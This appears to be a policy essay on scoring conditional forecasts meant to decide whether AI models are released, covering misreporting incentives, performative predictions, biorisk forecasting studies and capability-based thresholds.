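This format avoids the problem OpenAI caused by moving its thresholds, because the outcome doesn't depend on a company's own rating. GPT-7's causal role would be hard to judge, since investigators would have to find out how the attackers used it and whether it mattered. A bigger problem is that the forecast applies only if OpenAI releases GPT-7 without biological safeguards. OpenAI has added them to earlier models and will probably do so again, in which case nobody can ever score the forecast. A matching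 question about a release with safeguards would be more likely to get an answer.

### High forecasts that never get a score

Organisers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, because nobody can check a prediction about an action that nobody took (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026, *Decision-Relevant Predictions*). Under Abaluck's proposal, a high forecast can stop the release, which would leave the forecast untested.

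Suppose companies plan 100 releases. For 80 of them the true chance of a serious incident is 2%, and for the other 20 it is 20%. A regulator stops any release with a forecast of 10% or more. Each row of the table shows what happens if one forecaster alone advises the regulator.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the 80 | Forecast for the 20 | Releases that go ahead | Expected incidents | Expected average Brier score |
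|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2% | 20% | 80 | 1.6 | 0.020 |
| Alarmist | 2% | 90% | 80 | 1.6 | 0.020 |
| Complacent | 2% | 2% | 100 | 5.6 | 0.054 |

The accurate forecaster and the alarmist have the same record, however long they keep forecasting. Someone who forecast 20% for everything would stop all 100 releases and have no record. The complacent forecaster's mistakes appear in the record, but only because the dangerous releases went ahead.

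The remaining forecasts can still be tested fairly for calibration, because the regulator selected them by forecast probability and not by outcome. If about 2% of the releases forecast at 2% lead to incidents, those forecasts were well calibrated. The remaining forecasts provide no evidence about the calibration of forecasts of 10% or more.

Outside forecasters face a different problem. They may be unable to tell the two kinds of release apart and know only that the average risk is 5.6%. If the accurate forecaster is advising the regulator, an outsider should put the probability of an incident if this model is released at 2%, because only the safer models will be released. That is the correct conditional probability, but it is useless for deciding whether to release the model. Abaluck wants his forecasting models to use prices from public prediction markets, and those prices could be too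 low for this reason.

### Which way to misreport

The missing scores also give forecasters a reason to misreport. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an incident is 8%, and her forecast determines whether the release goes ahead. If she reports 8%, the release goes ahead and her expected Brier penalty is 0.074. If she reports 10%, the regulator stops the release and she receives no penalty.

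Paying her 1 minus her Brier score would instead tempt her to understate the risk. If she believed 15%, an honest report would stop the release and earn her nothing, while a report of 9% would earn her about 0.87 on average. Adding a constant to a proper score normally leaves the incentives unchanged, but here it determines whether she gains by exaggerating the risk or by understating it.

A regulator can fix this by giving every forecast that stops a release a penalty of 0.09, which is what a forecaster who put the risk at exactly 10% would expect if the release went ahead. A forecaster who puts the risk below 10% then expects a lower penalty by reporting honestly, and one who puts it above 10% does best to report at least 10%. But forecasts of 11% and 90% still get the same penalty, so the regulator learns only that the forecaster puts the risk at 10% or more. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025),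 in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, explain that this limit is general. If a decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about the options not chosen.

The fixed charge works because a pause has no uncertain outcome of its own to forecast. Choosing between two uncertain options is harder. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work in which one option has a 50% chance of success, the other has a 25% chance, and the decision maker takes whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. If she reports 20% for the better option, the decision maker takes the worse one, so her false forecast is never tested, and her expected penalty falls to 0.19 because the worse option's result is easier to predict. A regulator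 choosing between two sets of safeguards could be misled in the same way.

Forecasters may also care about the decision itself. Suppose the regulator uses the fixed charge, with $10 at stake for each full point of Brier score. A forecaster who believes 15% but reports 9% to get a model released expects to lose about 41 cents. That would matter little to someone with shares in the company, and Abaluck suggests that companies could run internal prediction markets among their employees, who may hold shares. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) designed scores that compensate for a forecaster's interest in the decision, but the organisers need to know roughly how large that interest is.

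### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change the event it predicts. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads governments to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low and makes the forecast wrong.

In an invented example, a published forecast of a major cyberattack prompts companies to improve their defences, so the chance of an attack is 20% minus half the probability the forecaster reports. The only correct forecast is 13.3%, which produces a risk of 13.3% and an expected Brier penalty of 0.116. But her expected penalty is lowest, at 0.099, if she reports 22.5%, which reduces the chance of an attack to 8.75%. That report makes an attack less likely than the correct forecast would, but it is more than two and a half times the true risk.

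More than one forecast can be correct if people's reactions to a forecast make the event more likely. In an example from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), a newspaper forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct. The Brier score gives 10% and 90% the same expected penalty, so the newspaper has no scoring incentive to choose 10%, the forecast that makes a run less likely.

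They also prove that if the forecast has only a limited influence on the event, organisers can design scores for yes/no questions that keep the error as small as they like. This is impossible for questions with three or more outcomes.

Stating the response in the question removes much of the problem. A forecaster can correctly say that cases will be high without social distancing and low with it, whichever the government then chooses. Abaluck's format includes the company's decision in the question by naming the release and its safeguards, but it leaves out how others, such as hospitals or firms that sell synthetic DNA, might react to a published forecast.

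### Releasing a dangerous model at random

The usual remedy for untested forecasts is to leave a small part of the decision to chance. A regulator could stop 99% of the releases with high forecasts and let a random 1% go ahead. To make up for the missing scores, it would multiply the penalty on each of those releases by 100. The expected penalty is then

0.01 × 100 × Brier score = Brier score

which is what the forecaster would face if every release went ahead. Forecasters don't even need to know the rule for choosing, according to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

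Releasing some models at random to keep forecasters honest is hard to accept when the risk is catastrophic. If the forecast is a 30% chance that a model will cause a million deaths, a 1% chance of releasing it means an expected 3,000 deaths. Lowering the chance of release to one in a million reduces that to 0.3 deaths, but the regulator would then stop about a million models for each one it released, so it would collect almost no evidence.

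A small chance of release also makes the penalties vary widely. If that chance is 1%, an honest forecaster who puts the risk of disaster at 30% gets no penalty 99% of the time. If release goes ahead, her penalty is 9 if there is no disaster and 49 if there is one. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, warn of this variance and of large worst-case losses for the organisers.

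Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. If the random draw required a regulator to release the model, the regulator would surely look for a reason not to, and forecasters who expected this would have no more incentive to be honest than without randomisation. Randomising is more realistic for milder risks, such as a small group of vetted users finding a way around a safeguard.

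Hudson instead proposes having two forecasters compete, each scored by her own penalty minus her rival's. Making the outcome easier to predict no longer helps, since it lowers both penalties equally. Suppose both believe the probability is 15% and the regulator follows the lower forecast. If one says 9% to get the model released, the other can stay at 15% and expect a penalty 0.0036 lower than her rival's. Hudson proves that this competition leads to the right decision in equilibrium, but assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, following the lower forecast would let one overconfident forecaster get a dangerous model released.

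Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring forecasts against something the decision maker will observe whatever she decides. For AI, that could be the result of a private safety test run before the release decision. This seems the most practical of the remedies, although it rewards forecasters for predicting the test result rather than the disaster.

### Epidemic risk if AI gains certain abilities

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected conditional forecasts much like the ones Abaluck wants. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They then asked how the answer would change if AI reached various capabilities or if governments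 and companies took precautions. These are the median expert's answers:

| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Like LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, many of these can never be scored, because their conditions won't come true. The rest will provide little evidence. If the true risk were 1.5% a year, it would take about 245 years on average for a forecast of 1.5% to build up a lead of ln 20 in logarithmic score over a forecast of 0.3%.

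The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% also doesn't measure how much danger the troubleshooting ability itself adds. An expert who learns that AI has matched the virologists will probably raise the forecast partly because they conclude that AI is advancing quickly in other ways too. Removing the ability might therefore reduce the risk by much less than 1.2 percentage points. Abaluck recognises the related limit that conditional forecasts can show a need for action without showing which action would work.

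### An error about the present

Most of the experts expected AI to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. But by April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The experts had answered only months earlier, so they were wrong about something that was about to happen or perhaps already had.

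A proper score doesn't need a special rule for this kind of error. The forecaster reported what she believed, and the score penalises her error. But the organisers need to score the capability separately from the epidemic, or the error may never show up.

Suppose an expert gives a 5% chance that AI will match the virologists by early 2026. She puts the 2028 risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if it does and 0.24% if it doesn't, so her overall forecast is about 0.3%. Once o3's result is published, she should raise that to 1.5%, even though she has learned nothing about epidemics. If the organisers score only her original forecast and no epidemic happens, her logarithmic score will be slightly better, by 0.012, than that of someone who knew about o3 and said 1.5%. Her 5% forecast for the capability gets a penalty of 3.0 as soon as the test result is published.

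Errors about the present are also the easiest to prevent. Organisers can run the test before the survey and give everyone the result, which would also have helped with the outdated Cybench baseline in the AI 2025 survey. They could also ask whether a named test would find the capability today, and have an answer within weeks. Inside access, as Abaluck proposes, should help even more, because companies can test their models long before release.

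### Testing forecasters on milder events

Since the disasters are too rare, Abaluck would test his forecasting models on more frequent events, such as release dates, the test scores of unreleased models, security incidents short of disaster, and success at persuading people to do something costly. He would also ask how much future models could speed up the training of other models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview sped up one small training program about 52-fold, compared with 4-fold for a skilled human. Forecasts of test results like these can also be scored even if the regulator stops the release.

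It is less clear that skill at such questions carries over to disasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the results of a trial testing whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. In the trial, 153 people had eight weeks to complete three tasks related to building a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete all three, but only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Superforecasters had predicted 16% for the AI group, and virologists had predicted 40%.

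Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on the troubleshooting test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. A regulator who checked their accuracy on only one of these questions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

The trial changed the typical forecast of disaster only a little, though its results surprised most of the forecasters. Before the trial, the median chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% for the whole group and 0.18% for the 15 people who best predicted the trial's results. After seeing the results, the whole group's median fell to 0.2%. If a similar trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast would rise to 0.7%. The forecasts of an outbreak moved much closer together after the trial, but the forecasters had also seen each other's answers by then,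 so the trial may not be the only cause.

### Forecast triggers and capability triggers

Measuring a capability avoids most of these scoring problems, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive minimum thresholds that every company could adopt and outsiders could check.

| Risk | Proposed trigger | Usable now? |
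|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model sometimes completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Yes |
| Automated AI research | The model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for three months | Yes, using benchmark scores |
| Biological weapons | The model substantially raises the estimated chance of completing the hardest stages | No |

The cyber trigger shows what a common standard could add. Of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 in its most recent evaluation. OpenAI added safeguards under its framework's cyber threshold. Anthropic's framework had no such threshold, so Mythos Preview's higher success rate didn't trigger anything under the company's policy.

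Even a measured trigger needs careful statistics. Anterola and colleagues want it to respond only when the completion rate is distinguishable from zero, but the confidence bound they use is above zero after a single success. The chance of setting off the trigger therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts, which they say should be fixed in advance. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of setting it off in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

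Abaluck's objection about timing applies most clearly to the trigger for AI research. Three months at five times the usual pace would produce 15 months of ordinary progress before the trigger takes effect. A forecast could give warning before the acceleration started.

A regulator would most want forecasts in biology, where there is no usable measurement. But Anterola and colleagues couldn't set a biological threshold partly because there are almost no sophisticated modern attacks to check estimates against, and a forecast of such an attack is just as hard to check. Replacing the measured trigger with a forecast would give the regulator a number to act on, but that number would be no better supported than the estimates.

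A sensible compromise would be to require more testing after a moderately high forecast, and a pause only after a bad test result or a much higher forecast. The forecasters would predict the test results as well as the disaster, so the regulator would collect evidence on the cases they considered risky instead of losing it. The regulator would still have to pause some releases based on forecasts nobody could check, particularly in biology, but fewer.

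Existing rules contain parts of such a system. Abaluck cites several frameworks that call for forward-looking risk estimates before a model's release, including OpenAI's and the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A general call for risk estimates is much weaker than a requirement to publish a probability that can stop a release. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which can't be assessed without some kind of forecast, though the wording gives no probability. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework, so a forecasting requirement would have force under that law only if the developer's framework included one.

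The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These reports could settle many forecasting questions about events short of disaster. Forecasters would need to know which incidents companies have to report, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain.
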